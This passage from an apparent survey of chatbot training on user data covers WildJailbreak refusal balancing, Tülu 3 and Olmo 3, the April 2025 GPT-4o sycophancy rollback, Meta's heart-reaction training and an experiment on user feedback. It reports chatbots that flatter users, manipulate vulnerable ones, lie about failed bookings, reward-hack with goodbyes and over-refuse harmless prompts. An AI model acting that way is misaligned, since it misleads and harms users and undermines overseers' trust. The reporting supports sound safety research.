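The plain harmless prompts only look alarming, like a question about how to eliminate the risk of bacteria in raw sushi. The adversarial harmless prompts put an innocent question inside the elaborate framing of a jailbreak. Without them, every elaborately framed prompt in the training data would lead to a refusal, and a model could learn to refuse based on the framing alone. It could then refuse the many people who write long or odd prompts for innocent reasons.

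To test this, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 300,000 general examples, with refusals removed, and different parts of WildJailbreak. The complete version used 50,000 examples of each kind. MT-Bench, in the last column, is a test of general conversation that GPT-4 scores out of 10.

| Safety data added | Complied, plain harmful | Complied, adversarial harmful | Refused, plain harmless | Refused, adversarial harmless | MT-Bench |
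|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% | 5.84 |
| Older public safety data | 66.0% | 67.7% | 7.6% | 0.4% | 6.10 |
| Plain prompts only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 6.4% | 1.2% | 6.21 |
| Adversarial prompts only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 2.8% | 6.16 |
| Harmful prompts only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 54.4% | 6.06 |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% | 6.29 |

The model trained only on harmful prompts refused more than half of the harmless prompts written in adversarial form. Adding harmless examples to the training data reduced these false refusals to 1.6%, or 4 of the 250 test prompts, while compliance with adversarial harmful requests rose only from 0.2% to 1.7%. Training on plain prompts did little to prevent jailbreaks, and a model trained on jailbreaks still answered a fifth of plain harmful requests.

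General ability barely declined. The MT-Bench score rose, and the AlpacaEval score, the share of a chatbot's answers that a language model judges better than a reference answer, fell from 75.9% to 74.6%.

The figures for adversarial prompts make the training look more effective than it is, because the same method produced both the training prompts and the test prompts. On a separate collection of jailbreak templates, training on the full set cut compliance from 66% to 14%. That test is not fully independent either, because WildChat users had pasted similar templates into the logs that supplied the tactics.

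Training on the older safety data, which included Anthropic's, left the model as willing as ever to answer plain harmful requests. The team suspects the problem lay in how they used the data. Developers had collected the responses in pairs to show which was better, and even the better one may be a poor example to imitate. Bai and colleagues had reported this weakness in their red-team conversations.

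### Tülu 3: GPT-4o as the judge

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how Ai2 turned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into chatbots with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Ai2 used 939,344 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, including 100,000 from WildChat's GPT-4 conversations and 50,000 from WildJailbreak. It rejected ShareGPT, an older collection of ChatGPT conversations, because the people who shared them had not agreed to have them used for training.

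When the team retrained the 8-billion-parameter model without WildChat, its average over 12 benchmarks fell from 60.1 to 58.9. The biggest drop was on a newer, harder version of AlpacaEval, from 12.4% to 7.5%. But the safety score rose from 93.1 to 95.2. This may be because some WildChat users had jailbroken GPT-4, and Ai2 generally kept GPT-4's original replies. When the team instead left out the safety data, the safety score fell to 74.7 and most other scores changed little.

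For preference training, Ai2 used a version of DPO that adjusts for the length of responses. Four models, drawn at random from a pool, answered each prompt. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen response, and the rejected response was picked at random from those with lower averages. In some pairs, one answer came from Tülu 3's own fine-tuned model, and this near-policy data improved the results. The choice of judge mattered little. When five language models each judged the same answers, the models trained on their ratings had average scores between 56.6 and 57.3.

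WildChat supplied at least 10% of the preference pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 33% for the 70-billion one. It is unclear how much the real prompts helped at this stage. In one comparison, adding WildChat prompts already used in fine-tuning raised the average score from 61.83 to 62.27, but also adding unseen WildChat prompts lowered it to 61.55. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since changing only the random seed in fine-tuning could move the smaller model's average by 0.3 points.

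Preference training raised the smaller model's AlpacaEval score from 12.4% to 33.5% but lowered its safety score from 93.1 to 87.2. The 70-billion-parameter model's safety score also fell, from 94.4 to 89.0. Lambert and colleagues had not asked GPT-4o to rate harmlessness, which could explain the drops.

### Olmo 3: a strong model against a weak one

For *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 trained its own base models and made two kinds of chatbot from them: Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which writes out its reasoning first. Ai2 used WildChat prompts at every stage.

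| Chatbot and stage | WildChat prompts | WildJailbreak prompts | What decided which response was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, fine-tuning | 302,406 | 49,965 | Nothing (imitation) |
| Instruct, DPO | 30,248 | 12,431 | Size of the model that wrote it, or GPT-4.1 |
| Instruct, reinforcement learning | 18,761 | None listed | Qwen3 32B, for open-ended chat |
| Think 7B, fine-tuning | 83,054 | 41,100 | Nothing (imitation) |
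| Think, DPO | 40,701 | 5,616 | Size of the model that wrote it |
| Think, reinforcement learning | 7,129 | None listed | Qwen3 32B, for open-ended chat |

Ai2 made many of the DPO pairs without a judge. Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, wrote the chosen response, and a version with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected one. The method comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) and assumes that training depends on the gap in quality between the two responses rather than the quality of either. An experiment on the 7-billion-parameter Think model supports this. Training it to imitate the larger Qwen model's responses lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, but training it instead to prefer them to the smaller model's raised the score to 72.9.

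GPT-4.1 judged other pairs of responses for Instruct. Ai2 first updated the Tülu 3 method with a better judge and better models, but got no improvement, probably because all the responses were now good. It did get an improvement when it made sure that weak models answered every prompt and used the worst answer as the rejected one.

Ai2's researchers were somewhat wary of the public's prompts. They limited WildChat to 35% of the DPO prompts, explaining in a footnote, "If you read Wildchat prompts for a month, you would too." They removed or thinned out bare greetings and requests for images. WildChat also contains a lot of role-play, and in one draft of the reinforcement learning data, one fictional character appeared 1,284 times among 57,819 samples. The team then allowed each character at most ten. A cap by subject is a reasonable substitute for InstructGPT's cap per user when there are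 no accounts to count.

Adding WildChat to a basic fine-tuning mix of 100,000 examples raised the AlpacaEval score from 5.8% to 19.2%, the largest gain on that test from any addition, while most other scores changed little. WildChat pairs real prompts with strong models' answers, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. AlpacaEval also uses a language model as judge, so the gain doesn't show that people would have noticed the difference.

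Safety data hurt performance more here than in Tülu 3. Adding it to the same basic mix cut a coding score from 23.2 to 14.0. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct and Think models were trained on similar safety prompts, but the Instruct model finished with a safety score of 87.6 and the Think model with 70.7. This may be partly because the answers used to fine-tune them came from different models.

In Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, as in InstructGPT, the public supplied prompts but did not choose the preferred responses. Models can still become more sycophantic without training on users' votes. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. The DPO data included 125,000 strong-against-weak pairs and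 125,000 GPT-judged pairs. Training on the strong-against-weak pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone.

### Users' complaints as a training signal

WildChat users often complained in their next message when the chatbot gave a poor answer. Ai2 did not use these complaints in its preference data. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied whether these complaints could improve a model.

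They first labelled by hand every user message after the opening one in more than 100 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Later in the conversations, more than half of the messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative: a rephrased request, a correction, or a question about something missing. To study larger samples, they had GPT-4o-mini find the feedback, but its labels were very noisy. It caught 36% of the messages that contained feedback according to the hand labels, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

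Praise was an unreliable sign of a good reply. The prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise the chatbot for going along with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of the praised exchanges were jailbreaks, with the user encouraging the model to continue. Training a model to repeat whatever earned praise would therefore reinforce some of the behaviour that WildJailbreak is meant to remove. Few of the complaints were about refusals, which made up under 3% of the replies in every group the researchers sampled.

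Liu and colleagues therefore focused on complaints. They had a stronger model write two replacements for each disappointing reply, one using the complaint and one from scratch, and a reward model compared them. On the LMSYS conversations, when the reward model was shown the complaint, it preferred the reply that used the complaint 48% of the time, so the replies written from scratch were about as good at satisfying the user. When it was not shown the complaint, it preferred the reply that used the complaint 19% of the time.

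Training on the informed replies improved results on MT-Bench, whose questions are short and written by researchers. It did not help on WildBench, a test closer to real use, with longer and more complex questions from WildChat conversations that Zhao and colleagues had held back. A follow-up such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" may be part of the problem, because it adds a request that was not in the original prompt. A model that learns to label the axis unasked will please that user but perhaps not others.

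The experiment used only 1,000 exchanges per set, and the complaints were about older models, not the one being trained. A company with fresh conversations from its own chatbot might do better. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) is more optimistic. It compares replies that a model revises using the user's comment with replies it revises using the conversation alone. If users do notice faults that language models miss, GPT-4o and Qwen3 will miss them too as judges.

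## GPT-4o in April 2025, when thumbs-up data helped make a model sycophantic

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the chatbot was flattering them excessively, and four days later OpenAI started to withdraw the update. The company said one cause was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI has not suggested that anyone cast false votes. If the votes were sincere, troll filters like those Meta tested for BlenderBot 3x would not have prevented the problem.

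### The update and the rollback

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI watched the early signs for two days. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, because this was the quickest way to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

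The earlier version that OpenAI restored had problems too. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that staff called the April version HH and the restored one GG. GG dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was including it when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG anyway because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding.

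Altman and other leaders had been getting puzzling emails since March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The thumbs-up reward was added in April, so it can't have caused them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. The April update, HH, was available for only a few days, so these cases are evidence about ChatGPT in 2025 more than about that update.

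### How the ratings changed the reward

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals to train ChatGPT. These measure whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The relative weights of these signals affect how the finished model behaves.

The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and more recent data. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check.

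An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose training maximises a weighted average:

score = w × primary reward + (1 − w) × user approval

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a bad business plan. A frank reply gets 0.8 from the primary reward and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary reward has weight w and user approval has weight 1 − w, the frank reply wins by 0.72 to 0.58 when w is 0.8, and by 0.68 to 0.62 when w is 0.7. At 0.6 the flattering reply wins by 0.66 to 0.64, and training starts to reinforce flattery. If two separate changes each lowered w by 0.1 from 0.8, a developer who tested them one at a time would still see the frank reply win.

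OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and hedges most of it, saying that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. The post does not identify the primary reward signal, give any weights, or describe the obvious experiment of training the same model again without the thumbs reward. In Hill and Valentino-DeVries's firmer account, OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and concluded that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

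It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, describes thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models, and says the mistake was focusing too much on short-term feedback. The later post, however, describes the ratings as an additional reward in this update. Earlier models may have learned from ratings in some weaker or less direct way.

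The emphasis on short-term feedback makes sense because people rate a reply soon after reading it. Someone ChatGPT has just encouraged to quit a job can say how the advice felt but doesn't yet know how it will turn out. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users may never give one to a mistake they found pleasant. Liu, Zhang and Choi had found a related bias in public chat logs, where users tended to praise chatbots for going along with inappropriate requests. Meta later used heart reactions to measure what happens as a developer gives users' approval more weight.

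### The decision to release

Before an update, OpenAI ran fixed tests of skills such as maths, coding and chat. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, and the danger here was that the model would agree too readily with sincere users. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.

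Engineers had made many candidate versions in April, and those that scored best for intelligence and safety went into A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and too extravagant in its praise of users.

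The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some felt the model was slightly off. Three employees told the reporters that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its Model Spec already discouraged the behaviour and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The company therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a few experts' impressions, and it released the update on the basis of the numbers.

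The A/B test may have correctly shown that users liked HH and returned to it more often. The loud complaints after the release don't disprove this, because the people who post about a chatbot are not a random sample of its users.

But these measures could not show whether HH's replies were truthful, since flattery can raise all of them. Thumbs ratings were also part of the training reward, so in the A/B test they were a poor check on what the model had learned from them. Meta's researchers had a similar problem when they scored BlenderBot with the reward model that had labelled its training data. Averages also hide small groups, and someone whom ChatGPT had drawn into a delusion might have counted as a satisfied daily user. OpenAI has not published the size or length of the test, so we can't tell whether a longer one would have revealed more.

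### An earlier experiment on winning users' approval

Research published before the April update had shown that training on approval could produce much worse behaviour than flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model from Meta.

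A language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. The researchers took the conversations with the best and worst ratings, labelled them as good and bad examples, and trained the chatbot on them with KTO, a method that learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down marks and that Hillel and colleagues also used. The updated chatbot then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising. The training included no other reward to counterbalance the users' approval.

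The study used four settings. In the main experiments, every user was "gameable", the researchers' term for a user whose good ratings the chatbot could win by harmful means.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking-assistance | News of a successful booking, even though the booking tool had failed | To lie about the booking, ignore the failure or talk the user out of going |
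| Action-advice | A good experience after taking a risk they had been unsure about | To leave out the dangers so that they would take it |
| Political-questions | Agreement with their opinions | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In one therapy conversation, a chef recovering from heroin addiction was nervous about a food critic's visit, and the trained chatbot recommended a small dose of heroin. In another setting, it encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection. Before training, the model had behaved well except for some lapses in action-advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme.

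The method only reinforces replies that get good ratings and doesn't search for manipulative strategies, so small differences between mostly harmless replies were enough to start the change. When the researchers gave trained models a private space to reason in, they found some signs of deliberate manipulation, but more often the models produced reasons why the rewarded behaviour was right.

### When only 2% of users can be manipulated

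Many people would rate an uncomfortable truth above encouragement to take heroin, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. They instructed the simulator to rate harmful replies highly for "gameable" users but not for the others. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to behave harmfully with them and normally with everyone else.

The chatbot could tell gameable users from the others because each conversation began with a memory, a short text about the user's history. The memories implied that gameable users were gullible and that the others were independent. The researchers showed the effect with two nearly identical versions of a chef called Mateo, who had shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. The chatbot praised the independent Mateo for admitting that his anger was doing harm and offered to help him find its causes.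 It told the gullible Mateo that his family and staff were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

The chatbot learned how to treat independent people from the ratings of the other 98% of users. Those ratings did not weaken what it had learned about the remaining 2%, because it could get the highest total reward by treating each group differently. The result resembles the backdoors that Rando and Tramèr created with false labels, but here the trigger was a description of the user, and no attacker had planted it.

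The memory text made the task easier than it might be in practice. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the researchers made the clues less obvious. The chatbot could still learn to distinguish the groups by unrelated personal traits, subtle differences in the first message, or the user's reaction to its first reply, though it had slightly more trouble in some of these cases.

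### Safety data, filters and standard tests

The researchers first tried mixing safety examples into each round of training, including Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data. This did little to stop the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests.

| Training | Sycophancy when answering questions | Sycophancy when giving feedback | Toxicity |
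|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Action-advice, all users gameable | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

Lower scores are better. The chatbot that manipulated 2% of users scored about the same as the untrained model, and the one with added safety data looked much safer. The tests contained none of the cues that brought out the harmful behaviour. A general sycophancy test might well have caught GPT-4o's flattery, which was obvious to many people, but it could miss a model that flatters only certain users.

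Next, Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and one version used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking-assistance setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking, which a filter is less likely to catch than an outright lie. When one user worried that subtitles might be tiring, the chatbot agreed and suggested watching a trailer before buying a festival pass.

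Filtering had a different weakness in therapy-talk and political-questions. It removed much of the obviously harmful material, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline cases that passed the filter. A company that screens thumbs-up data for clearly dangerous replies could have the same problem.

### How much simulated users can show

A simulated user rates replies as instructed, so the experiment can't show how many real people can be gamed. The researchers say the simulated ratings are plausible for at least some minorities of users, and that even a small minority is enough. But real people might be harder to identify, and the same person might reward flattery at one time and honesty at another.

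OpenAI's training also differed in combining user approval with other rewards, whereas this experiment used approval alone, apart from the attempted remedies. GPT-4o was a much stronger model than Llama 3 8B, which might have made it better at resisting bad lessons or at working out what each user wanted to hear. OpenAI has not reported that GPT-4o learned to identify vulnerable users. The experiment is evidence that honest-looking ratings can teach targeted manipulation, but weaker evidence that they did so in April 2025.

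Williams and colleagues did not test real users because repeated deployments would have been costly and exposing people to such a chatbot could be unethical. They cite a separate study in which training on human judgments made models better at convincing people of wrong answers. They also note that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging dangerous acts involved companion apps that optimised for user feedback. Those cases suggest that optimising for feedback may contribute to the harm, but such apps may also attract more vulnerable users.

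Paid annotators can be fooled too, but a chatbot usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. User feedback comes from the person the chatbot has been talking to, perhaps for months.

### Making sycophancy a reward signal

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and might let volunteers try some models early. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings, though its first post had said it would change how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

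GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored responses for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use, and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages likely to provoke sycophancy, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the slower reasoning version scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of the fast version's replies was 69% lower than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% lower for paying users.

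The A/B results show that this kind of test can detect sycophancy when someone scores the replies as well as counting users' reactions. However, OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether the scoring method used in the test differed from the one used in training. If they were the same, GPT-5 may partly have learned to satisfy the scorer. The baseline was also the latest GPT-4o, not the withdrawn April version. OpenAI doesn't explain what a score of 0.145 means in terms of actual replies, so it can't be compared with xAI's sycophancy figures for Grok.

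According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but it could not pick up harmful patterns over long conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI updated the default model again after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that this cut the share of responses that fell short of its standards in mental health conversations by 65% to 80%.

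Some users found GPT-5 cold and missed the old model. That October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also still trained at least one part of the product on user behaviour. The GPT-5 system card says that the company continuously trains the router, which decides whether the fast or the reasoning model answers, on signals that include when users switch models and which responses they prefer.

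OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and for conversations about mental health, built around cases its models had handled badly. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes mental health tests in which a simulated user acts as an adversary. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of emotional reliance for users under 18 that draws on difficult real conversations. Because OpenAI chooses hard cases for these tests, the scores don't measure how often a model encourages dependence in ordinary use.

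### Replaying real conversations before a release

OpenAI began testing new models on ordinary conversations to estimate how often problems will occur. The method, which it calls deployment simulation, cuts off a recent ChatGPT conversation after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply, and an automated grader checks it for misbehaviour. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model to check the forecast. OpenAI piloted these estimates in the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking and did so again for GPT-5.5.

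*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compared forecasts with what happened after four releases in the GPT-5 series. The team included Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who had led the manipulation experiment and later joined OpenAI. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They removed identifying information and left out temporary chats.

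In 13 comparisons where the rate of some kind of prohibited content had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5, their method predicted the direction correctly 12 times. OpenAI's existing tests, which used deliberately difficult prompts, were right 7 times. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts of the exact rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but some were much worse. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each problem would be as common as it had been with the previous model.

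Tests built from real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of genuine ones and nearly all examples from traditional tests.

Replaying conversations could have helped in April 2025, because it compares versions of a model by their replies rather than by how much users like them. But someone has to tell the grader to look for flattery. The 20 kinds of misbehaviour the researchers tracked include encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing delusions, but not sycophancy in general. The researchers also audited the replies for new kinds of misalignment. They found that this would have caught one problem before the release of GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator but presented the action as a search.

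The simulation underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would encourage unhealthy emotional reliance, one of the problems closest to the GPT-4o episode. It predicted 10.6 such replies in every 100,000, but the rate after release was 32.1, up from 12.6 with GPT-5.2. The simulation generates only one new reply per conversation, which might explain part of the error if dependence builds up over many exchanges. However, the researchers found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, and most of their largest errors came from differences between the test system and the real product.

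OpenAI also searches past conversations for signs that a user's mood has worsened, and has AI judges examine whether ChatGPT did something wrong. OpenAI says it uses mood only to find conversations worth checking, not as a target to optimise. This avoids rewarding the model for keeping people happy. The method is less suited to finding sycophancy, because undeserved praise may put a user in a good mood.

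## Meta AI, trained on heart reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and they do this for about one reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the chatbot to earn more hearts and tested the result on the public. They tried three different weights for users' approval in training and published them, so their results show what changes as approval counts for more. OpenAI never published the weights it used for the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

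### Choosing hearts and predicting them

The team wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. It tested how hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down on a new user's first day related to whether the user was still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for other first-day behaviour such as the number of prompts sent. Users whose heart ratio was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

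People who already like the chatbot probably give more hearts and also come back more often, so this link doesn't show that earning hearts makes people stay. Ten percentage points is also about 100 times the average of 0.1%, and the largest gain Meta later achieved was 0.028 percentage points. Even if the link were entirely causal, and the ratio means hearts per reply, that gain would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

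Because hearts are so rare, a model that always predicted "no heart" would be right 99.9% of the time and be useless. Han and colleagues therefore over-sampled them, building a dataset of a million examples in which 100,000 replies had hearts. Each example contains up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. They then gave a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters a new output layer that produces a single probability, p, which they call P[Love]. The loss is

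loss = −log p, if the reply got a heart

loss = −log(1 − p), if it did not

If the model gives a reply a 10% chance of a heart, the loss is 2.30 if the user gives one and 0.11 if not. The over-sampling inflates the probabilities, so a prediction of 10% corresponds to about 0.1% in real use. The inflation does no harm when the developer only needs to know which reply is more likely to get a heart.

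A label of 0 gives the model much less information than a label of 1, because it covers replies that people disliked, replies that they liked without reacting, and every reply to a user who never gives hearts. The examples also come from separate conversations rather than pairs of replies to the same prompt, so the model can do well by recognising the kind of conversation in which people give hearts, whatever the chatbot wrote. On 5,000 later conversations, it scored a reply with a heart above one without a heart about 85% of the time, but a warm "thank you" from the user may explain many of those successes.

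To test how much the lack of paired replies mattered, the team kept only one reply from each of Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons, marked good or bad. A reward model trained on these was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between two replies than one trained on the original pairs. That is encouraging, but crowdworkers had judged every reply in Anthropic's data, whereas Meta's users reacted to very few of the replies they saw. P[Love] was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

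### Refusals and hostile data

People rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when the chatbot is right to refuse, so P[Love] sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. The team used a small safety classifier to try to remove the training examples that taught this bias, but the bias shrank only slightly.

Han and colleagues do not explain why filtering did so little. One likely reason is that hostile users were only part of the cause. A filter can remove a dangerous reply that earned a heart, but the many sensible refusals that earned none remain in the data. The filters that Meta's researchers had tested on SafetyMix were meant to find false labels, and the labels on these refusals accurately recorded how people reacted.

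In the end the team did no major filtering and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the adversarial examples it kept. That reward protects against harmful content better than against other kinds of manipulation. Because it was trained to detect unsafe replies, it may not penalize a plausible lie, such as the false financial news that Hillel and colleagues planted with votes. A single user could also dominate the hearts on a topic, since 10,000 replies would normally attract about ten, and a user who gave twenty more would supply two thirds of the total.

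### Three rewards with different jobs

The team started from a Llama 3 chatbot with 70 billion parameters and trained it on three tasks at once. Each task had its own reward model and its own prompts. The helpfulness and safety reward models learned from annotators' choices between pairs of replies, and P[Love] learned from users' hearts. For each prompt the chatbot wrote four replies, and training moved it toward the one that the task's reward model scored highest, with a KL penalty to limit drift. In simplified form, the training maximised

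0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety + w × hearts

The team tried w = 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and called the results baseline, moderate and aggressive. The weights don't add up to 1, so hearts made up 9% of the total weight in the moderate version and 23% in the aggressive one, where they had the same weight as safety.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
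| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Hearts per 100,000 replies | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The hearts and the goodbyes come from the public test, and the other scores from fixed sets of prompts.

Han and colleagues report a 4% loss of helpfulness for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret, because only the gaps between reward scores are meaningful. The moderate version scored 0.07 points below the baseline, which under the Bradley-Terry formula implies that annotators would prefer the baseline about 52% of the time. The aggressive version scored 0.25 points below the baseline, which implies a preference for the baseline about 56% of the time. So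 the aggressive version's loss of helpfulness was noticeable but modest.

Dividing the work among three reward models makes sense in principle. Users know whether they enjoyed a reply, and trained annotators can recognise a good refusal that the user resented. The developer can also change how much each reward counts without relabelling anything. But the safety reward did not fully offset the effect of rewarding hearts. Violations rose from 11.4% to 12.8%, which fits poorly with the paper's statement that the training maintained safety. The rise could be partly chance, since Han and colleagues don't say how many prompts they tested, and tripling the weight on hearts did not increase violations further.

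They also kept the safety weight at 0.3 throughout. Without a version that had a higher weight, or no safety reward, we can't tell how much protection the reward gave.

A more basic weakness is that each reward model scored replies to a separate set of prompts. The safety reward model scored replies to prompts designed to provoke harm, while P[Love] alone scored replies to ordinary prompts from Meta AI's users. On those ordinary prompts, only the KL penalty discouraged charming but useless replies, so the chatbot had to carry over what it had learned about helpfulness and safety from the other two tasks. Han and colleagues suggest that future work give the hearts reward only to replies that also have a high helpfulness score.

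### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

For the public test, Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each. The moderate version received 9.7% more hearts per reply than the baseline, and the aggressive version received 28% more. Hearts remained rare even with the aggressive version, rising from 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies.

Heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, though they didn't get longer. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and said goodbye more often.

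The goodbyes came from a pattern in the training data. People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. P[Love] learned to associate farewells with hearts, but it could not detect that the user was often leaving anyway, pleased with an earlier answer. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the chatbot for saying goodbye. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn.

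Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version. In one of their samples, however, the moderate version answers a greeting by saying it was nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day.

The word "bye" accounts for little of the gain in hearts. Even if every additional goodbye earned twice the average number of hearts, raising the share of such replies from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by about 2%, not 28%. Most of the increase must come from something else, such as the warmer tone or farewells that use other words. Banning "bye" would therefore leave most of what the chatbot had learned in place.

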